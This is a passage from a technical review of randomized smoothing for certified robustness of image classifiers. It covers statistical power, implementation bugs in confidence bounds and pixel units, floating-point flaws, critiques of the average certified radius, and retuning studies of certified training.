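| 0.5 | 71.1 | 57.0 | +14.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 38.1 | 38.4 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 29.5 | 28.6 | +0.9 | 2.5 |

The lead at r = 0.5 is more than five standard errors, so the choice of images cannot explain it. At r = 1.5 and 2.0, the figures do not show which method is better.

### Comparing two methods on the same images

Certifying both networks on the same images makes the comparison much more precise, because an image that both certify, or that both fail on, doesn't affect the difference in certified accuracy. If the networks disagree on a fraction d of the N images, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(d/N).

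Suppose two networks are tested on the same 500 images and disagree on 10% of them. If the networks are equally good, each of the 50 disagreements is equally likely to favor either network. One network's lead then has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. If each network were tested on a separate set of 500 images and scored near 50%, the standard deviation would be 3.2 points.

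In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet table, CAT-RS certifies 35.2% of images at σ = 1.0 and r = 1.0, and SmoothMix certifies 33.6%. Every accuracy in the two rows is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 test images. If both networks were tested on the same 500 images and disagreed on 50 of them (10%), CAT-RS's lead of 1.6 points is 8 images, from a 29 to 21 split of those 50. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least that uneven about 32% of the time.

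The conclusion depends on the assumed 10% disagreement rate, since the table does not show the actual rate. The 8-image lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the networks disagreed on 12 images or fewer. At r = 0, CAT-RS leads by 4.0 points, or 20 images. Under the same assumption, chance would produce a lead that large less than 1% of the time.

To count the images on which two networks disagree, a team needs the result for each image, so the records supplied with *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* are more useful than a table of percentages. The calculation compares only two trained networks, so showing that one training method is better than another also requires training with several seeds.

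### Detecting a one-point gain

An experiment should commonly have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% significance test. To meet this standard for a gain of one percentage point, it needs a standard error of at most 0.36 points on the difference.

Reliably detecting a one-point gain in certified accuracy takes about 3,900 images if both networks are tested on the same images and disagree on 5% of them, 7,800 if they disagree on 10%, and 15,700 if they disagree on 20%. If the networks are tested on separate sets of images and score near 50%, each needs about 39,000. Testing both networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images is therefore enough if they disagree on 10%. With 500 ImageNet images and the same disagreement, the smallest gain a team could reliably detect is about 4 points.

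The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between training runs. The table uses the standard deviations that Súkeník and colleagues report at r = 0 and assumes that every network is tested on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

| σ | Standard deviation between runs | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 55 |

The two smaller counts should be one or two higher, because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from its own runs. The estimate of 55 seeds is very uncertain. The range for the true standard deviation from nine runs is about 1.3 to 3.6 points, which corresponds to 25 to 200 seeds.

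Using 55 seeds for each of two methods would mean certifying 110 networks. On one graphics card, that would take about 190 days at the 2019 speed with 100,000 copies per image, or about ten days at the 2026 speed with 10,000 copies.

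## Pixel units, statistical code and software

Two teams can use the same network, noise level, sample size and test images and still report different certified accuracies because their programs differ. Some programming mistakes only make the certified radii smaller, but others make them too large, so the program reports certificates that the theorem does not support.

### The units of the noise

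Image classifiers usually standardise pixel values by subtracting each colour channel's dataset mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues add noise to pixel values between 0 and 1 and standardise afterwards, in the first layer of the base classifier, so both σ and the certified radius are in pixel units. The channel standard deviations are 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for CIFAR-10 and 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for ImageNet.

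Many programs standardise images as they load them. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2 and a team adds noise with σ = 0.25 after standardising, the noise in pixel units is about 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) still gives a valid radius, but in standardised units. An image with a lower bound of 0.977 on p_A gets a radius of 0.5, which is about 0.1 in pixel units. If the team reports the radii in pixel units without converting them, every radius is about five times too large.

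The mistake looks like a big improvement because the network classifies images with a fifth of the intended noise. After conversion to pixel units, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies drops from 0.95 to 0.19, so certified accuracy at r = 0.25 is zero. The three color channels have slightly different standard deviations, so a safe conversion multiplies the radius by the smallest one, which is 0.1994 for CIFAR-10.

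A team can also add noise after standardising the images in training, but before standardising them in certification. In pixel units, the training noise is then 0.05 and the smoothing noise is 0.25. The certificates are valid, but certified accuracy will probably be low because the training noise is far too weak. The 2019 networks standardise their own input, so a program that also standardises images while loading them will standardise them twice.

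Some comparisons in the 2019 paper deliberately use other units. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with networks that other teams had trained on preprocessed images, and they preprocessed the images in the same way before adding noise. For the networks of Wong and colleagues, this meant dividing by 0.225, so the σ of 0.6 is 0.135 in pixel units and a radius of 0.5 is 0.11. The comparison is fair because both methods use the same units, but its radii do not belong in a table with the paper's other results.

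Cohen and colleagues warn that some of their CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the rest of the paper. They give this warning for a comparison with a different method, whose listed preprocessing only subtracts 0.5 from each pixel. Subtracting a constant does not change the distance between two images. Judging by the listed settings, the warning is more necessary for the comparison with Wong and colleagues.

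### The confidence bound

Cohen and colleagues compute the lower bound on p_A with one call to statsmodels, a Python statistics library:

`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The "beta" method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, and `[0]` selects its lower end. According to the statsmodels documentation, this method puts half of the error probability in each tail. CERTIFY uses only the lower end, so the call doubles α to leave the full 0.001 in that tail.

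The documented defaults are a normal approximation and an alpha of 0.05, so a call with only k and n returns an approximate bound with a nominal error probability of 2.5%, 25 times the usual α.

The table lists mistakes in this part of the program and their effects.

| Mistake | Effect on certified radii | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| α not doubled | Slightly smaller | Valid |
| Clopper–Pearson with the default alpha of 0.05 | Slightly larger | Holds with probability 97.5%, not 99.9% |
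| Normal approximation | Infinite when all copies agree | Invalid |
| Guess and count taken from the same copies | Almost unchanged | Error probability up to about 2α |
| Selection copies added to k but not to n | Larger | Invalid |
| Base classifier left in training mode | Larger or smaller | Invalid |

Failing to double α halves the error probability in the lower tail. With 100,000 copies, this reduces the radius cap from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. For an image with an observed share of 0.99, the radius shrinks by only about 0.002σ.

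The documentation for statsmodels 0.14.4 lists no option for one-sided intervals, but a newer version does. A team that requests a one-sided interval and still doubles α gets an error probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001. The program runs normally and the radii barely change, so the mistake is easy to miss.

#### When all copies agree

If every copy receives the same class, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero, so the lower bound is exactly 1. Since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, the program certifies the image at every radius. The next table compares the two methods for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

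| Copies in the guessed class | Clopper–Pearson radius | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 2.29σ | 2.29σ |
| 99,999 | 3.74σ | 3.94σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | Infinite |

The two methods agree for most images, so checking only a few may not reveal the problem. The clearest sign is a certified accuracy above zero beyond the radius cap, for example at r = 1.0 with σ = 0.25. The average certified radius also becomes infinite if all noisy samples of even one image receive the same prediction. Slightly larger radii can be correct, since *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives a valid bound that improves on Clopper–Pearson.

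#### Counting the selection copies again

If a program uses the same batch of noisy samples to guess the top class and to count how often that class appears, instead of a separate batch for each, the error probability can reach about 2α for an image with two nearly tied classes.

CERTIFY uses 100 selection copies for the first guess. Adding them to both the count and the total does even less harm, because they make up only 0.1% of the sample. Adding them only to the count is much worse. If 99,900 of the 100,000 fresh copies and all 100 selection copies receive the guessed class, the program records 100,000 successes out of 100,000, and the radius rises from 3.00σ to 3.81σ.

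A small change can break the guarantee, as in *core.py*, a public program on GitHub adapted from the 2019 code. Its main routine correctly doubles α and draws fresh copies. A second routine uses the form of the theorem that includes the runner-up. It picks a class from the first batch but computes the radius from the two most common classes in the second. It then returns the picked class with that radius, even if a different class was most common in the second batch.

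The standard routine almost always abstains after a wrong guess. For an image with p_A = 0.55 and a single rival class, the second routine would return the wrong class about 13% of the time, with a radius of about 0.11σ, although the allowed error probability is 0.1%. The second routine also uses the full α for each of its two bounds, when α should be split between them.

#### Training mode

The binomial calculation assumes that the base classifier labels each noisy copy independently. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales each image using the averages of the whole batch. A copy's label then depends on the other copies in the batch, and the bound no longer applies. The adapted program avoids this by switching the network to evaluation mode before sampling.

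### Rounding errors in the noise

Even a correct program breaks an assumption of the theorem because computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that receives a certified radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies about 0.8 away.

Their example has a single pixel with the value a = 210/255, or about 0.82. The base classifier returns class 1 for an input x if

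(x − a) + a = x

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation is always true. A computer rounds after each operation, so the equation can fail. If x is a plus some noise, the two roundings almost always give x back. If x is 0 plus some noise, the equation is true only about 46% of the time. The classifier can therefore detect which pixel value the noise was added to.

At σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of *a* receive class 1. Voráček and Hein's simple bound gives a radius of 1.26, and the Clopper–Pearson bound would give 1.9. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at pixel value 0, which is 0.82 away from *a* and therefore within both radii.

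Voráček and Hein applied the same trick to images by building a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes merged into two. It has a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could use such a classifier to deceive a certification agency.

The proof fails because it relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping. With rounding, noise may give a pixel in one image a value that it can't produce from the other image. Suppose each of 1,536 pixel values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, has a 99% chance of being reachable from both images. The chance that all of them are is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Without further assumptions about the base classifier, its labels for noisy copies of one image then give almost no information about its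 labels for noisy copies of the other.

#### The repair and its cost

Voráček and Hein avoid the problem by never adding noise in floating-point arithmetic. Their method relies on ordinary images storing each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

1. Make rounding to whole pixel values part of the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it still applies.
2. Calculate the probability of each possible rounded noise value to high precision.
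3. Draw a random 64-bit integer and use it to select a noise value with the right probability.
4. Add the noise value to the pixel as a whole number and limit the result to a fixed range.

The method assumes only a source of fair random bits. In the single-pixel example, it certifies a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance to the adversarial example.

The running time depends on whether the program reuses the noise. The table lists seconds per image on one graphics card, with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image.

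| Dataset | Standard method | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Reusing one set of noise for all test images keeps each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent. Cohen and colleagues' formula for turning measured accuracy into a lower bound on true certified accuracy assumes these errors are independent, so it does not apply to such a run.

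The repair hardly changes certified accuracy for ordinary networks. Voráček and Hein certified released SmoothAdv networks with and without it on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With 100,000 copies, the results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images. With 10,000 copies, the largest difference was 1.0 point, at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, which is close to the radius cap of 1.60. Rounding errors are therefore unlikely to cause gaps between honest teams' results. But as Voráček and Hein point out, similar percentages do not prove that the standard certificates are correct.

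They also failed to reproduce an earlier floating-point attack on smoothed classifiers by Jin and colleagues. They suggest that the adversarial examples it found may have been artifacts of random sampling. The attack apparently used a simple majority vote, without a confidence bound, to decide whether the class had changed. It also tested many altered images in turn, which makes a chance success more likely.

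#### Random-number generators

The repair still depends on the computer's random-number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can tamper with the generator. The first replaces the noise distribution. The second is harder to notice because it changes only one bit in every 64 the generator produces. The paper concludes that current standards for random-number generators do not protect machine learning against such attacks.

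The certificate is valid only if the noise has the stated distribution, and a table of certified accuracies is no evidence that it does. Still, tampering is an unlikely explanation for a difference between two research papers.

### Software that no longer runs

A second team may be unable to run the original program. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to repeat certified-robustness results with VeriGauge, a toolkit released with *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). *SoK* is a large survey that benchmarked more than 20 methods for certifying networks or training them to be certifiable.

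Moulton and colleagues started with a recent graphics card, an RTX 4090, and current system software. They ran into a series of obstacles.

| Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|
| Current repositories no longer offered some required packages | Found the packages by hand |
| One package contained code for Python 2 | Corrected its installation file |
| VeriGauge needed an old version of TensorFlow that Python 3.8 and later do not support | Installed Python 3.7 separately |
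| VeriGauge could not use the new graphics card | Switched to an older computer with a GTX 1080 |
| The tests used up 16 GB of memory | Added 64 GB of swap space on disk |
| The tests then requested 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB | Ran a smaller part of the benchmark |

In the end, 16 of the original tests ran "more or less successfully". The team examined one method in detail, kReLU, on MNIST.

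All eight methods that they name, including kReLU, analyse the inside of the network instead of sampling its predictions, so none is a smoothing method. Li and colleagues treat smoothing as a separate family and list smoothed networks in a separate table. The study is therefore evidence that research software in this field stops working, but it does not show whether published smoothing results are repeatable.

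Its numerical comparison is also weaker than it looks. Moulton and colleagues compare accuracy on unaltered images, not certified accuracy.

| Label in the benchmark | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05 | 95.00 |
| Adv1 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89 | 96.00 |
| Adv3 | 83.27 | 78.00 |
| Cadv3 | 35.87 | 28.00 |

They call some of the differences profound and attribute them to poor reproducibility. But every re-run figure is a whole percentage, which suggests they tested only 100 images. With that many images, the standard error is 3.7 points for an accuracy of 83.27% and 4.8 points for 35.87%. The two largest gaps are 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors, so the choice of test images could explain both.

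Moulton and colleagues recommend better documentation, archives of old software versions, and containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A container would have solved the Python and TensorFlow conflicts but not the memory shortage, and it would still have relied on the host computer's graphics driver.

Smoothing programs should be easier to keep running because certification needs only the network's predictions and a binomial bound. The adapted program is 163 lines long and uses four common scientific libraries, while VeriGauge requires more than 20 packages. In the DSRS reproduction, the original code worked, and the main obstacle was computing time.

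Even short programs can stop working when a library changes. PREDICT uses SciPy's `binom_test` function. In 2020, a developer on the SciPy-Dev mailing list proposed replacing it with `binomtest`, which returns an object instead of a single number. Cohen and colleagues last updated their repository in May 2019, before that proposal. The adapted program imports `binom_test` at the top, so if the installed SciPy version lacks that function, certification fails too, even though CERTIFY never uses it. Deleting the import is enough to run CERTIFY. To run PREDICT, a team also has to call `binomtest` and read the p-value from the object it returns.

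## How the evaluation protocol changes which method wins

Two teams with correct programs and identical networks can still disagree about which training method is best, because the ranking depends on the radius, the number of noisy copies (n), and how they reduce an accuracy curve to one number. That number is usually the average certified radius (ACR), which Sun and colleagues argue researchers should stop using.

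### The case against the average certified radius

The simplest example from Sun and colleagues has two classes with equally many images, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images, with p_A = 1. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. The table gives the ACR of each. The first three rows are theirs, and the last two follow from the same formulas.

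| n | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking by ACR changes twice between n = 50 and n = 200, and after that the useless classifier stays ahead. Its ACR is half the radius cap, which grows with n, while the other classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28.

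The crossing points are approximate because the calculation uses each image's expected count. Random variation in the counts would raise the second classifier's average by about 0.01, which is as large as some of the gaps in the first three rows.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any ACR if n is large enough. This is unlikely to be a problem on real datasets. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier's ACR is a tenth of the maximum certifiable radius, or 0.38 at σ = 1.0 and n = 100,000. On CIFAR-10 at that noise level, Gaussian training reaches 0.534 and CAT-RS reaches 0.815. The constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ noisy samples per image to match CAT-RS.

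Their second argument applies at ordinary values of n. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) rises slowly when p_A is near one half and very steeply when it is near 1. Its slope is

σ√(2π) × exp(r²/2σ²)

where r is the radius at that p_A. The slope is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99 and about 3,600σ at the cap for n = 100,000. Raising an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its certified radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising another image's p_A from 0 to 0.76 adds the same amount, because the radius is zero until p_A passes one half. A training method can therefore raise the ACR by perfecting images that the network already classifies well, even if it gives up on others.

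The steep slope comes from the robustness theorem, so it affects certified accuracy at large radii too. Sun and colleagues point out that the slope doesn't mean the gain is easy to achieve. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes. The problem specific to the ACR is that extra radius on one image can make up for losing another image entirely.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

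The same trade-off appears among real networks. The table lists Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 in order of ACR. The other columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
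| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

Gaussian training's certified accuracy is 2.4 points higher than SmoothMix's at r = 0.25 but 13.9 points lower at r = 1.0. Ranking the seven methods by ACR gives the same order as ranking them by certified accuracy at r = 1.5, and nearly the reverse of the order at r = 0. Relative to Gaussian training, SmoothMix's lower accuracy below r = 0.25 reduces its ACR by only about 0.013, while its higher accuracy above r = 0.5 raises it by about 0.19.

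The certified-accuracy curves of two methods usually cross. The full table allows 21 pairwise comparisons at each of three noise levels. One method is better than the other at every listed radius in only 9 of these 63 comparisons.

Papers have nevertheless used the ACR to claim that their method is best. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, all of which used CERTIFY and proposed general-purpose smoothing methods. Ten changed the network or its training and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the ACR, and by the survey's count seven based the claim on the ACR alone, meaning that the method did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Some of the seven may also have cited particular radii where their method led, so the count is better evidence that methods rarely improve certified accuracy at every radius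 than that the papers considered only the ACR.

### What happens to the hard images

Sun and colleagues call an image hard if its p_A is below one half, and they used gradient size to estimate how much hard and easy images influence training. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one. The ratio was 0.78 for Consistency, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. The newer methods therefore shift weight towards easy images, but a higher ratio doesn't always come with a higher ACR. Consistency has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

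Their own training method deliberately favours easy images by discarding and resampling training data and searching for noise that still causes mistakes. It discarded 9% of the CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0, yet its ACR matches or exceeds that of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it achieves 85% to 96% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training.

This shows that a method can reach a record ACR without trying to make every image robust. It is less clear that neglecting hard images causes the loss of accuracy at small radii. The next table separates two of the method's steps, using the paper's CIFAR-10 measurements in per cent. The larger radius is 0.75 at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 otherwise.

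| σ | Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 50.0 | 32.4 |
| 0.25 | Discarding only | 81.2 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| 0.25 | Noise search only | 76.7 | 55.6 | 44.3 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.50 | Discarding only | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 |
| 0.50 | Noise search only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 |
| 1.00 | Discarding only | 46.8 | 37.6 | 28.7 |
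| 1.00 | Noise search only | 47.3 | 37.0 | 27.1 |

At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, discarding hard images lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 points at r = 0 and raises it by about four points at r = 0.5. The network would probably have misclassified most test images like the discarded ones anyway. The loss at r = 0 comes from the noise search, which concentrates on images the network already classifies correctly. Discarding alone clearly reduces accuracy only at σ = 1.0, where the method discards far more images.

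Not every newer method loses accuracy at small radii. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training at r = 0 (43.6% each) and beats it at every larger radius listed. That comparison apparently covers only 500 images, but it is an exception to the claim that these methods always sacrifice accuracy on hard images.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and r = 2.0, Gaussian training certifies 6.0% of images and the newer CAT-RS certifies 19.3%, about three times as many, so CAT-RS is better for a user who needs protection at that radius. They object to calling CAT-RS better without naming the radius. In their example, a face-recognition system could have a high ACR and still consistently fail on particular people.

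### Two replacements for the ACR

For a fixed n and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all σ at each radius. This suits someone who first decides which radius matters and then looks for the best network. Applying the rule to their CIFAR-10 table, which has three noise levels, gives the following results in per cent.

| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
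|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
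| Sun and colleagues | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

The method built to exploit the ACR wins at every radius except r = 0. Gaussian training has an advantage at r = 0.25 when σ is fixed at 0.5, but loses it here because the other methods can use σ = 0.25 at that radius. The recommended rule therefore doesn't penalise a method for favouring easy images, although it does stop a gain at one radius from hiding a loss at another. It has the same weakness as SmoothAdv's headline row, because a team that trains more networks gets more chances to win each column.

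#### The distribution of p_A

Their second proposal is for comparisons in which n may change. A paper would report, for every p between 0.5 and 1, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with p_A of at least p. One network is better than another for every n only if its share is at least as high at every p.

With σ and n fixed, this is the curve of certified accuracy with the horizontal axis relabelled, because each radius corresponds to one value of p_A. The advantage is that a reader can convert it to another n and α without running the network. Sun and colleagues work through a case with σ = 1.0, n = 100 and α = 0.01, settings that might suit a small device. To find the certified accuracy at r = 0.5:

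1. Find the lower bound on p_A that the radius requires, which is Φ(0.5/1.0), or 0.691.
2. Find the smallest count out of 100 whose Clopper–Pearson bound reaches 0.691. It is 81.
3. Treat every image with p_A of at least 0.81 as certified, and read that share off the distribution.

For their own network, they read off 31.6%, compared with 36.5% at n = 100,000. With 100,000 copies, an image with p_A = 0.81 has a radius of about 0.86. Interpolating to that radius between the entries at 0.75 and 1.0 in their published table gives an estimate of 32.6%, slightly higher than 31.6%.

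The same interpolation for other methods shows that the ranking of real networks can change with n. The last column is approximate.

| Method, σ = 1.0, r = 0.5 | n = 100,000, α = 0.001 | n = 100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| CAT-RS | 37.2 | 32.8 |
| Gaussian | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 36.5 | 32.6 |

Consistency and CAT-RS swap places, but the margins are under one point and could be due to chance. The change is much larger for Gaussian training, which ties with Sun and colleagues' network at n = 100,000 but falls almost six points behind at n = 100. This is because many of its images have a p_A between 0.70 and 0.81, which is enough with the large sample but not the small one.

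The conversion assumes that the shares measured with 100,000 copies equal the true probabilities, which is nearly correct. It also replaces a random outcome with a sharp threshold. An image with p_A = 0.81 gets 81 or more correct copies only slightly more than half the time, and one with p_A = 0.75 still does so about 10% of the time. These errors partly cancel over a test set, so the result estimates the average over many runs.

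The conversion is unreliable for samples larger than the original, as are the projections by Cohen and colleagues. Each distribution also applies to only one σ, because changing the noise changes every p_A.

### Reporting since the critique

No one appears to have published a rebuttal to the critique. The few later papers considered here mostly report certified accuracy at fixed radii, often alongside another summary of the radii.

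| Paper | Main results | Other summary |
|---|---|---|
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) | Certified accuracy at each radius | None |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (2026) | Certified accuracy at each radius | None |
| *RRISE* (2026) | Certified accuracy | Distribution of radii, and average radius on borderline images |
| *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) | Certified accuracy at three radii | Median radius |
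| *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* (2026) | Certified accuracy at each radius | Median radius |

The first of these is by Sun and colleagues and, unsurprisingly, has no ACR column. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to network traffic and uses only 200 noisy copies, which caps the radius at 1.83σ. A median radius is harder to inflate than a mean, because increasing the radius on images already above the median doesn't change it. However, the median is zero whenever a classifier fails on more than half the images, as most CIFAR-10 networks do at σ = 1.0.

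Some recent papers still use averages. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how the ACR falls with n, writing it as an integral over the distribution of p_A. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses one σ per method by the area under its certified-accuracy curve, which is close to choosing by ACR. That paper also uses "ACR" to mean absolute certified accuracy, so counting papers that contain the abbreviation would be misleading. Most of these papers propose new ways to certify rather than train, and the ACR was always more common in training papers. There are also too few of them to show that the field has abandoned the ACR.

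### Evidence from deterministic certified training

Nobody has yet retuned the main smoothing methods under one protocol, but two teams have retuned the methods of a neighbouring field, deterministic certified training, in this way. This field trains networks whose robustness a program can prove by analysing the network, without sampling. The attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The basic method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Later methods include CROWN-IBP, which computes tighter ranges, and SABR and MTL-IBP, which combine ranges with adversarial attacks.

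*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) put these methods into one code library, corrected errors in how earlier programs normalised batches of images, tuned each method, and gave every network the same verifier and time limit. The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP before and after these changes, in per cent, with gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, reported / retuned | MTL-IBP, reported / retuned | Gap, reported / retuned |
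|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 / 98.26 | 98.38 / 98.37 | 0.43 / 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 / 93.80 | 93.62 / 93.90 | 0.52 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 / 55.99 | 63.24 / 64.41 | 10.39 / 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 / 35.28 | 35.44 / 35.41 | 0.47 / 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 / 19.82 | 26.09 / 27.73 | 8.22 / 7.91 |

The gaps of eight to ten points mostly remain. The gaps of about half a point shrink to about a tenth of a point, so most of each smaller gap was due to a neglected baseline.

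Mao and colleagues add that earlier papers trained with three random seeds and reported the best result. CTBENCH uses one fixed seed for its main results and reports three-seed averages separately. This is an improvement, but the main certified accuracy is above the three-seed average in 23 of 30 cases. If results above and below the average were equally likely and the cases were independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time. A likely reason is tuning with the same seed that produces the published number.

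#### The 2026 retuning study

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each method the same budget of 300 trial settings per benchmark and a broad range to search. They collected each method's Pareto front instead of looking for one winner. The Pareto front is the set of networks for which no other trial was at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one.

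The older methods improved most. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's reported lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.3 points in the original papers, 7.3 in CTBENCH, and 3.6 in the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues. In that comparison, CROWN-IBP reaches 60.9% certified accuracy and 76.3% clean accuracy, up from 57.1% and 67.6% in CTBENCH. At ε = 8/255, all the methods perform about equally well, and plain IBP is among the best choices for someone who values clean accuracy.

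To stay comparable with earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings based on test-set results, which they call clearly problematic. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. On the test set, every front from this second search was worse than its test-tuned counterpart at ε = 2/255, and almost every one was at ε = 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overstated performance. Tuning on the test set should produce a gap in this direction, but how much of the gap it explains is less certain. If the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining 80% of images, part of the gap comes from having less data. Their own record results also come from the test-tuned search.

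Each trial used one seed, so a setting could enter the front by chance. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so they counted only larger differences from earlier results.

#### What carries over to smoothing

Choosing settings on test images has the same effect in smoothing, because the effect depends only on picking the highest of several noisy scores. Smoothing baselines also need to be tuned as carefully as new methods, and the Gaussian baseline's dependence on noise copies is a sign that smoothing papers also fail to do this. Mao and colleagues write only that unfair comparison "may generalize" to smoothing, and they leave a smoothing benchmark for future work.

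No one has tested how much the published gaps would shrink. The two studies cover a different kind of attack, different networks and different training methods, so their percentages cannot be used to correct these gaps. Smoothing also has no verifier that can time out. The closest equivalent to a time limit is n, whose effect is much easier to calculate.

Comparing methods by their whole Pareto fronts would probably change some smoothing results. Sun and colleagues varied the maximum number of steps in their noise search at σ = 0.5, which gives several points on their method's front. Entries are certified accuracy in per cent.

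| Network | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 6 steps (published) | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, 4 steps | 62.0 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2 steps | 66.2 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |

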